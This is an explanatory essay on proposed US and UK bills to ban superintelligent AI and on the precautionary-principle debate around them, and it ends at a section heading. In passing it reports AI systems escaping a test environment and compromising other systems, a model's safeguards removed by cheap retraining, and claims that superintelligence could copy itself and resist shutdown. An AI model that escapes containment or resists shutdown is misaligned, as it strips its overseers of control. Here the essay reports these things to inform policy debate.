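# Precautionary law to protect humanity from advanced AI: the forms it could take and the objections to it

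## What it means to legislate before harm is proven

A precautionary law is one that a legislature passes against a danger before the harm has happened or anyone has proved that it will. For example, some rules keep a medicine off the market until its maker has tested it. Since September 2026, legislators in two countries have proposed such laws for artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar ban. According to Stan (2026),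 in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

The AI that these bills would ban may not exist yet, and some critics think nobody can write a good law for it. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objected that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, so a ban would rest on flimsy measures and stop AI models from improving at all. He would rather the authorities enforce existing law when an AI system commits fraud or breaks into a network, and amend that law narrowly where it falls short.

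### Superintelligence, loss of control and compute thresholds

Superintelligence generally means AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. A statute needs a tighter definition, and the drafts so far differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short public summary of their bill, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. At the launch on 23 September, the sponsors used a narrower wording, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*: AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Only the summary's wording would cover a system that equals a competent person at many tasks but beats that person at few. Both wordings also include any system that could disempower humanity,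 however it performs on other tasks.

The British bill covers AI that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the human authorities concerned, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill leaves out the comparison with human ability.

So Raus is wrong if he means that nobody has offered a legal definition, but he has a stronger case if he means that there is no agreed test for applying one. Under a definition based on ability, someone has to choose which tasks count and at how many of them a machine must beat people. Computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* pointed out, so regulators would have to decide when the range of those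 tasks had become too broad. A definition based on effect is closer to what lawmakers fear, but to apply it to an untried system, a regulator has to predict what that system could do to a state.

Both bills focus mainly on loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and that no company or government knows how to keep it under human control. Other dangers from advanced AI do not involve loss of control. A criminal who misuses a model, for example, still controls it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists human extinction from misaligned superintelligence (a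 system whose goals conflict with people's) alongside geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors.

People also speak loosely about losing control of AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a ban on systems "that humanity cannot fully control". Read literally, that might cover much of the AI already on sale, since a model that sometimes ignores an instruction is not fully under control. But its operator can still switch it off, and in the stricter sense control is lost only when the operator no longer can.

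Since ability and effect are both hard to measure beforehand, drafters often turn to a quantity they can count. A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers through enormous quantities of multiplication and addition, and a developer can estimate the total before the run begins from the number of chips and the running time. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the American bill's pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion). A threshold like this lets a company know in advance whether its model will be covered. But the number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger, because a model just under the threshold may be more capable than one above it if its makers had better data or methods.

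### Two meanings of putting humanity first

Supporters of these laws often say they want to put humanity first, which can mean two separate things. One is protecting human survival and control, the purpose of a ban on systems that nobody could stop. The other is protecting the standing of humans in law and in decisions, which covers who may hold rights, own property, run a company or pass judgment on a person. Much of the argument about standing concerns legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which humans and companies have and AI systems do not.

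In a column for *The Atlantic*, which Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarised in Ukrainian, Sanders called AI an existential threat and asked for a pause, but much of the column concerned human standing. He objected to the idea, which OpenAI's Sam Altman put forward in 2017, that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He also objected to Anthropic's Dario Amodei allowing that AI models might be conscious, and to Argentine president Javier Milei's call for "non-human corporations" managed by AI agents. In response, he cited Pope Leo XIV, who wrote in an encyclical in May that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed.

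A country could secure either aim without the other. It could ban every dangerous system and still let harmless AI agents own companies, or it could refuse AI any legal rights and leave developers free to build something that no one can switch off. The two aims also depend on evidence in different ways. Whether an AI system will escape control is a forecast that events could confirm or refute. Whether a safe and competent machine should sit as a judge is mostly a question of values, although findings about machine consciousness would have some bearing on it. Waiting for proof of harm makes much more sense as a policy for the forecast than for the question of values.

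### Law made in advance and liability after harm

Raus prefers to rely mainly on liability, where a victim or prosecutor brings a case after the harm happens and a court decides who must answer for it. English law already provides much of this. According to a summary by Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that businesses could be liable for AI harm they never intended. An employer might be liable for the way its staff use AI, and a doctor or lawyer for failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability rules, a business might have to pay even if it was not at fault.

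Liability law does not require the legislature to predict harm, and it gives companies that expect to pay for damage a reason to prevent it. But it needs a claimant, a defendant who can pay and a court that still functions. All three remain after fraud, hacking or breach of privacy, which are Raus's examples. None would remain after human extinction, and after a lasting loss of control, courts might have no power over the AI system. Some of the disagreement about whether existing law is enough therefore arises because the two sides have different harms in mind.

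The weakness of law made in advance is that the legislature has to predict harm, and when it predicts badly it burdens people who would have hurt nobody. Del Schlangen makes a similar complaint in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), writing that the American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That description is accurate, but it fits speed limits and medicine licensing equally well, so it isn't a decisive objection by itself. His more damaging point is that the sponsors have described models already in use as having abilities the bill forbids. If so, the bill would cover much more than a hypothetical future machine.

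Advance rules and liability can be used together. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a statement of principles adopted by governments, covers both. Principle 13 commits states to develop law on liability and compensation for victims of pollution. Principle 15, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, deals with damage that has not happened yet.

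### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off measures against it. Any version of the principle has three parts: a kind of threat, a level of evidence and a response. In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the threat is "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, the evidence may fall short of "full scientific certainty", and the response is "cost-effective measures", which states are to take according to their capabilities.

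This modest rule removes one excuse for inaction but does not require governments to take any particular action. A state may still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or would not work.

The Wingspread statement, from the late 1990s, goes much further. As quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, it applies to any threat of "harm to human health or the environment", with no requirement that the harm be serious. Precautionary measures "should be taken", with no mention of cost. The person who proposes the activity, rather than the public, has to carry the burden of proof.

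Suppose a company wants to train a new AI model. A respectable minority of researchers think that it might escape human control, most of their colleagues doubt it, and no available experiment can settle the matter. On these same facts, three different rules give a regulator three different orders:

- If the regulator must prove harm before it acts, it can do nothing, and the company goes ahead.
- Under Principle 15, or rather an equivalent for AI, the regulator may not give the missing proof as its reason for waiting. It still has to find a measure that is worth its cost. It might require tests before release, or it might conclude that nothing on offer is worth the money and let the company proceed.
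- Under the Wingspread rule the regulator should act, and the company has to show that the model is safe. If no accepted method of showing this exists, the model stays unbuilt until someone finds one.

If Sobel is right that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, applying the Wingspread rule to it would have much the same effect as banning it outright.

The best-known critic of the precautionary principle is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose objections Ethics Unwrapped reports. He calls the principle "hopelessly vague", because it does not settle how much precaution is enough, and "incoherent", because regulation can also do harm. A rule that holds back AI might also hold back vaccines that AI would have helped to develop, and a regulator who took precautions against every threat would have to take them against the regulation itself. The charge of incoherence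 applies most strongly to the Wingspread wording. The word "cost-effective" in Principle 15 partly answers it by letting a government count the benefits it would give up, but Principle 15 does not explain how to value the loss of everyone.

Writers who apply the principle to AI disagree most about the evidence it requires. Ethics Unwrapped accepts that AI threatens serious damage but doubts that the science is firm enough to trigger the principle, and concludes that the principle probably offers little help. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. It argues that the danger of extinction is generally agreed to be above zero, that extinction is irreversible, and that international law therefore already obliges states to act, though it acknowledges that lawyers still dispute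 the principle's exact legal contours. Principle 15 does not settle the disagreement, because it rules out a demand for full certainty without setting any minimum. Those who think "above zero" is enough have to explain why every imaginable catastrophe does not call for a law, and those who want more evidence have to say how much more and whether it could arrive in time.

### Risk, uncertainty and timing

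Decision theorists separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A town with two centuries of flood records faces a risk. If a flood that does £50 million of damage comes on average once in a hundred years, the expected loss is £500,000 a year, and the council can compare that with the yearly cost of a barrier. No such record exists for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. But that is one informed person's judgment, and nobody can check it against a count of past cases. Sunstein thinks some of the hardest cases for precaution arise where a product has large benefits, the worst outcome is catastrophic and its probability is difficult or impossible to specify.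 Ethics Unwrapped observes that AI is such a case.

Waiting might turn some of the uncertainty into something more like risk, but it could also leave a government less able to act. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, industries and habits have grown up around it and it is hard to change. Writers on AI policy call a version of this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on thin evidence may impose an unnecessary measure, while one that waits for firm evidence may have no time left to act.

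Both dilemmas can be used to argue for or against a ban. Supporters will stress how hard it becomes to change course later, while opponents will stress how little lawmakers know now and how likely they are to target the wrong thing. Each side needs to show how fast the opportunity to change course is shrinking and how quickly knowledge is improving, and the dilemmas provide no evidence on either question.

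In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In early November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Legislation is moving more slowly. The American bill was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Sanders has said that he will reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

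## The case for acting in advance

Supporters of an early AI law argue that nobody could undo the worst harms, that AI develops faster than legislatures act, that resistance to new rules will grow the longer lawmakers wait, and that the people who profit from rapid development carry only part of the risk. They do not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. Irreversibility matters most, because if a country could recover from anything an AI system did, it could legislate late and learn from its mistakes.

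### Why a later law might come too late

Lawmakers usually write safety rules after accidents. When a boiler explodes, investigators work out why, and the next law requires a better valve. This works only if people survive the accident and can still act on what they learn. If advanced AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to write the next law. After a lasting loss of control over AI, people might know what had gone wrong but be unable to correct it.

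Smaller harms can be irreversible too. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law review article by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment on a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help a user who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. After researchers at MIT spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Once people have copied a model's files, nobody can recall it as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. Arbel and colleagues point out that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed than of how close anyone was to starting a pandemic.

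Arbel and colleagues also describe a training run at OpenAI in which a coding error reversed the reward signal. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. By then the model was producing nothing but sexually explicit text, which human raters had been told to mark lowest. That error was easy to fix, but Arbel and colleagues want regulators to treat such an event as a major accident, because some errors in design, training or testing might be impossible to fix afterwards.

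A legislature that waits for a serious accident will have to pass a law from scratch while AI continues to improve. Arbel and colleagues warn that regulators may struggle to keep up if capabilities advance irregularly and sometimes sharply. An early statute doesn't have to foresee everything, since lawmakers can amend it as new threats appear. But by about 2018 the lawyer Jacob Turner was already arguing that it might be too late to shape AI's development unless we acted then. Legislatures can still act eight years later, so either they had more time than he feared or they have already lost some of their influence without noticing.

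Delay also strengthens the opposition to a law, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. Once water companies, telephone networks and electricity grids depend on AI, restricting it would disrupt all of them. Arbel and colleagues compare AI with coal, which brought great benefits and which governments are still struggling to limit long after industry came to depend on it. At a congressional hearing, an IBM representative has already urged Congress to regulate only particular applications of AI, such as credit decisions and the screening of job applicants. However, businesses usually come to depend on a technology because it is useful, so some of the later resistance would fairly reflect the benefits lost by restricting it.

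The last claim is that companies have too little incentive to avoid catastrophic risks. Suppose a company worth 100 takes a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected loss to society is 10, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 1, and it will go ahead for any profit above that. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about research: companies have much more incentive to make AI capable than to make it safe. AI executives would also die in an extinction, which should make them careful, but each has only one life at stake, and a company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway gains little safety by stopping alone.

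### Regulating when nobody knows the odds

Some opponents argue that the state should not act on a danger nobody can calculate. The computer scientists who write as AI Snake Oil make a version of this argument, holding that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. He argues that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

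A regulator that insists on quantifying risks can end up ignoring an obvious danger. According to *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. One of the rulings Farber cites is from 2002, the year after the attacks of 11 September.

For cases like this, Tokson recommends maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities. The regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who follows maximin takes B. In the same way, Tokson argues, a government that faces a meaningful risk of catastrophe from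 AI should regulate now rather than wait until it can measure the costs and benefits.

Maximin, strictly applied, gives no reason to pass a law that makes extinction less likely without ruling it out, because the worst outcome is the same with or without the law. To prefer the law, a government has to care how likely that outcome is, and likelihood plays no part in maximin. Tokson recommends maximin but does not hold to it rigidly, since he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it would block outweigh the harms.

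Arbel, Tokson and Lin also address what the law should regulate. They want rules on AI as a technology, covering how developers design, train and test a system, as well as rules on particular uses. They give four reasons:

- Some risks exist wherever the technology operates. A highly capable autonomous system is hard to understand and predict whatever its owner wants it for.
- A separate law for each harm would be slow and expensive to pass, and would leave gaps.
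- Developers cannot guarantee that customers will use a general-purpose system as intended, and regulators cannot follow every copy.
- New harms will appear that no list of forbidden uses includes.

They take most seriously the objection that caution would deprive humanity of enormous benefits. They answer that many of those benefits bring harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and that regulation does not mean a complete ban. They add that avoiding extinction may be worth giving up even huge gains, because human life is already very valuable and people would go on innovating without super-capable AI. If an asteroid or a terrible pandemic threatened, a government could relax the rules. They also see a moral duty to take the safer route, since future generations could still choose to speed up.

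These answers defend licensing much better than they defend a ban. Arbel and colleagues say they do not aim to ban AI research and development, though they think prohibition might suit attempts to build AI that repeatedly improves itself. Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill can use the argument about extinction, but they can't also reassure people that most of the benefits would still arrive.

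### The break-even condition

Since maximin ignores likelihood, a government needs another way to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against the certain cost of a law. A simple method uses four quantities: the probability *p* that the harm happens without a law, the size *L* of the loss, the share *r* of the risk that the law removes, and the cost *c* of the law.

Without the law, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With the law, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but the country also pays *c*. The law is worth having if it lowers the total, which happens when

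*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the condition *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*). The figures below are illustrative. One unit is 1% of a year's national income, so a loss of 1,000 is ten years' income.

| Case | *c* | *L* | *r* | The law pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, law removes half the risk | 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Loss that the country can repair for 20, law removes half the risk | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 20% |
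| Permanent loss, law removes 1% of the risk | 2 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20% |

In the first case, the law is worth passing even if the harm is very unlikely. If the country could repair the damage, the harm would have to be fifty times more likely to justify the law, so irreversibility matters a great deal. The harm must be just as likely to justify a law that would barely reduce the risk, even if the damage is irreversible. Proving that superintelligence could end humanity is therefore not enough to justify such a law.

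Most disputes about these laws are about one of the four terms:

- *p* is at issue when people argue about the evidence of danger. Whether clear warnings would come first also matters here, because a government that expects a warning can wait for a better estimate.
- *r* is at issue when critics say that developers would move abroad, that one country cannot control the others, or that lawmakers know too little to restrict the right thing. If a law drove development to more reckless companies, *r* could even be negative.
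- *L* is at issue when people disagree about whether society could recover.
- *c* is at issue when opponents point to medicines, growth and freedom that the law would cost.

The objection that legislation is premature usually concerns both *r* and *c*, because a badly aimed law removes less risk and burdens more harmless work. The condition is little help with human standing, where people disagree mostly about values.

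The condition also reduces what a regulator needs to know. In the first case in the table, the regulator doesn't have to know *p*, only whether it is above 0.4%. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis and gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth passing because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But he says the method fails when the costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to enormous and nobody can assign probabilities to them. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Yet all four numbers are far above 0.4%, so if the true chance lay anywhere in that range, the uncertainty would make no difference in the first case, though it would in the other two.

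Tokson thinks people can estimate *p* by splitting it into three steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, its goals conflict with ours, and it then wipes us out. He cites some history for each step. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, an AI system trained to sort data learned to delete it, and humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of *p*. If they are 50%, 40% and 25%, *p* is 5%, well above the 0.4% threshold. If each is 10%, *p* is 0.1%, and the law fails the test. His examples make extinction conceivable, but they don't establish which set of numbers a regulator should use.

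### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as developing a wilderness. They showed that if better information is coming, a comparison of today's expected gains and losses is biased towards the irreversible choice, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later. Economists call this option value.

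Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a new kind of AI system that has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 500. Allowing it now is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average, which is better than never allowing it. Now suppose that ten years of research would reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay would cut the gain to 80. A government that waits will allow the system only if it turns out to be safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average, which is better than allowing it now.

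The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning. If the ten years reveal nothing, the government faces the same gamble with a smaller prize. The gamble is then worth 72 − 50 = 22, and the government should have gone ahead at the start. A pause on AI therefore has option value only if safety research makes progress during it. This is a serious problem for a ban so broad that it stops researchers from building the systems they need to study.

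Opponents can also use option value to argue for delaying the law. Sunstein notes that until 2023, US government guidance advised regulators who lacked data to consider postponing a rule until they had more, while warning that delay also has costs. Whether the government should delay the technology or the law depends on whose harms would be harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a statute, or include a sunset clause that ends it on a set date, whereas extinction is permanent. But a law can also do permanent damage. If a pause delays a cure by ten years, people whom the cure would have saved will die in the meantime.

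### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle is incoherent because strong versions of it forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may mean burning more coal. Long tests on new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but leave other patients without good ones.

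Even spending money can cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer and richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein applies this to a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Some economists estimate that one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, and on that figure the rule might have caused about 30 deaths a year. Other estimates run as high as $50 million, and Sunstein does not endorse any of them. He argues that a regulator who must avoid every possible harm can neither adopt the arsenic rule nor reject it.

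Applied consistently, the Wingspread rule would also require proof of safety from anyone who proposed a ban. But Sunstein calls the Rio wording unobjectionable, and his charge of paralysis does not apply to a government that weighs the risks on both sides, since the break-even condition can include the risks that a law creates. Suppose a ban on advanced AI adds a 0.2% chance of some other loss of 1,000, perhaps from a pandemic that AI would have stopped. That adds 2 to the law's cost and raises the threshold in the first case from 0.4% to 0.8%. The law becomes harder to justify, but the government can still reach a decision. Supporters of a ban do have to count that extra risk, and a promise to relax the rules in an emergency is only a partial answer, because the AI that people needed might take years to build. Arbel and colleagues concede that there might not be enough time, but reply that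 this cannot justify having no regulation at all.

Sunstein himself later defended a narrower kind of precaution. Arbel and colleagues quote his suggestion of an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks that nobody can assign a probability to. In *Maximin* (2020), he called maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he thought it attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

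In his 2024 article, Sunstein borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited people who cannot assign probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. AI may well meet the conditions about probability and outcomes, but it plainly fails the one about gains, since Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to wealth, health and safety. He therefore asks regulators to compare how much worse the worst case is with how much they would lose by preventing it. He ends closer to Tokson than his earlier writing suggests. Where a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he lists AI among the examples. If people end up taking too many precautions,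 he adds, "so be it". He and Tokson still disagree mostly about whether waiting is imprudent and how much a particular law would give up.

### Pascal's mugging

Another objection concerns *L*. It draws on Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can always promise more. If you decide by multiplying probabilities by pay-offs, some promise will be large enough to make you hand over the wallet.

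The break-even condition has the same weakness. Anyone who calls extinction a loss of a billion units can justify a law that costs 2 units and halves the risk, even if the chance of extinction is one in a hundred million, because the law would prevent an expected loss of 5 units. The same calculation would justify laws against almost any imaginable disaster.

Supporters of AI laws reply that the *p* for AI is not tiny. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If *p* is 10%, a law that costs 2 and halves the risk is worth its cost whenever *L* exceeds 40, which is less than half of one year's national income, so *L* need not be astronomical. The reply would fail if *p* were one in a million. It answers the objection if the estimates are meaningful, but Tokson accepts that they are only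 the best guesses of people in the field.

Gardiner would also screen out fanciful threats before any calculation, by counting only outcomes that are in some sense realistic. Sunstein points out that a regulator who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must already know something about its probability, so the screen cannot work under complete uncertainty. It does exclude the mugger, and regulators routinely make judgments of this kind. The hard cases are threats that some experts find realistic and others do not, as is now true of superintelligence.

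The size of the possible loss is also not enough to decide where to spend limited money. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with less severe but still extremely bad hazards that have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on one catastrophic hazard, it may have nothing left for the disasters that are likely to happen. Supporters who say only that the danger from AI is above zero, as Druzin and colleagues do in arguing that states already have a duty to act, give that society no reason to put AI ahead of the other catastrophic hazards. To justify that priority, they have to defend a value for *p* and explain how the law would reduce it.

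## Laws that would ban superintelligence

The two bills of September 2026 would make building superintelligence a crime, punishable by up to life in prison in Britain and up to 20 years in the United States. They would also restrict the steps that lead towards it, since a prosecutor who had to wait for a finished superintelligence might be too late. These restrictions would affect many more companies than the ban itself, and they contain most of the drafting problems.

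### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published it on 7 September, the day before Alex Sobel was due to present it to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Pinsent Masons' report on the bill that Sobel introduced describes the same definition of superintelligence as the draft, so the central clause probably did not change before the bill was introduced, though smaller details may have.

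Under clause 3, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The damage has to result from that ability, so a faulty program that shut down the power grid without overcoming the authorities would not count, however bad the damage. But "circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", so a system that could attack the grid and evade the police might qualify even if it were poor at everything else.

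The draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

- **Precursor resources** are measurable inputs to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as one and could add others. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a customer it suspected of an offence.
- **Precursor skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
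- **Precursor accelerants** are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the designs or methods of new AI without a person approving each main stage in advance.

Suppliers of compute would mostly have to do paperwork, while AI developers would have to take precautions to avoid improving the precursor skills. Automated AI research would be banned outright.

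Clause 7 creates two main offences: intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or help develop it, and acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. A person can commit either offence without succeeding in building anything. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping, as does work on an accelerant. A defendant charged with the intentional offence cannot plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research.

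The recklessness offence is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a British company trains a model to write better software. Tests then show that the model breaks into computer networks on its own far more often than the last version did, which the company never intended. A prosecutor would have two main things to establish:

1. There was a substantial risk that the work would help to develop superintelligence. Clause 8 presumes this if the work materially improved a precursor skill, which means that an expert would see a meaningful increase in the model's ability.
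2. The company did not consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have done. If the company had skipped a relevant precaution that the Home Secretary required, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data, that would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The presumption of risk has no similar exception for contrary evidence. A court might therefore decide that the company could dispute that it was careless, but not that the risk existed. Even excellent methods for controlling a superintelligence would not help the company's defence much, because clause 8 requires the court to disregard precautions that manage the risks from such a system rather than prevent anyone from building it.

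Under clause 13, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" before requiring any precautions. The assessment would have to explain how AI work could improve a precursor skill, how each precaution would reduce that danger, why the precautions are adequate together, and why they restrict no more than the threat requires. The minister would have to review it at least every six months. It would mostly provide evidence about *r*, the share of the risk that the law removes in the break-even condition. Clause 13 also requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, but it does not require the minister to estimate the benefits that the country would give up. The assessment also does not cover the ban itself, which would stay in force whatever the reviews found.

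Anyone convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or of carrying out automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the models, code, data and hardware involved, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them. A developer that broke only the rules on precautions would face a fine.

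Employees could also be guilty if they took part in their employer's offence. They would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known they were, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who warned her managers and then carried on would not have this defence because she knew about the danger. The draft would protect her if she reported the work to the authorities in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. But the Act would come into force after three months, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up that protection.

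Even if no one had committed an offence, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work on a model for up to six months if the model's precursor skills were approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could renew the order after explaining why to Parliament.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September has "match or exceed", but their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has only "exceeds". A press release issued on the same day as the summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used "surpass". The Associated Press received the bill before its publication, and its reporter, Cappelletti, also wrote "exceeds". The bill that Congress received therefore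 almost certainly requires a system to be better than people, and "match" seems to be left over from an earlier draft.

A system that falls short of this standard could still be illegal if it had "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This alternative resembles the British definition, but it concerns danger to humanity as a whole rather than to one country's security. ControlAI had used an effect-based definition before. According to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an amendment that Sobel supported defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The new British bill drops international stability, so it can cover a system that doesn't threaten other countries.

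Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the American bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input, according to Common Dreams. Britain's ban on automated AI research has the same target.

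The pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its safety rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and need its approval before releasing one. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

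Certain company decision-makers, and people outside companies, who recklessly broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business for good. The British draft has longer prison sentences but would let a convicted company survive.

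### How the definitions would apply to GPT-6 Astra

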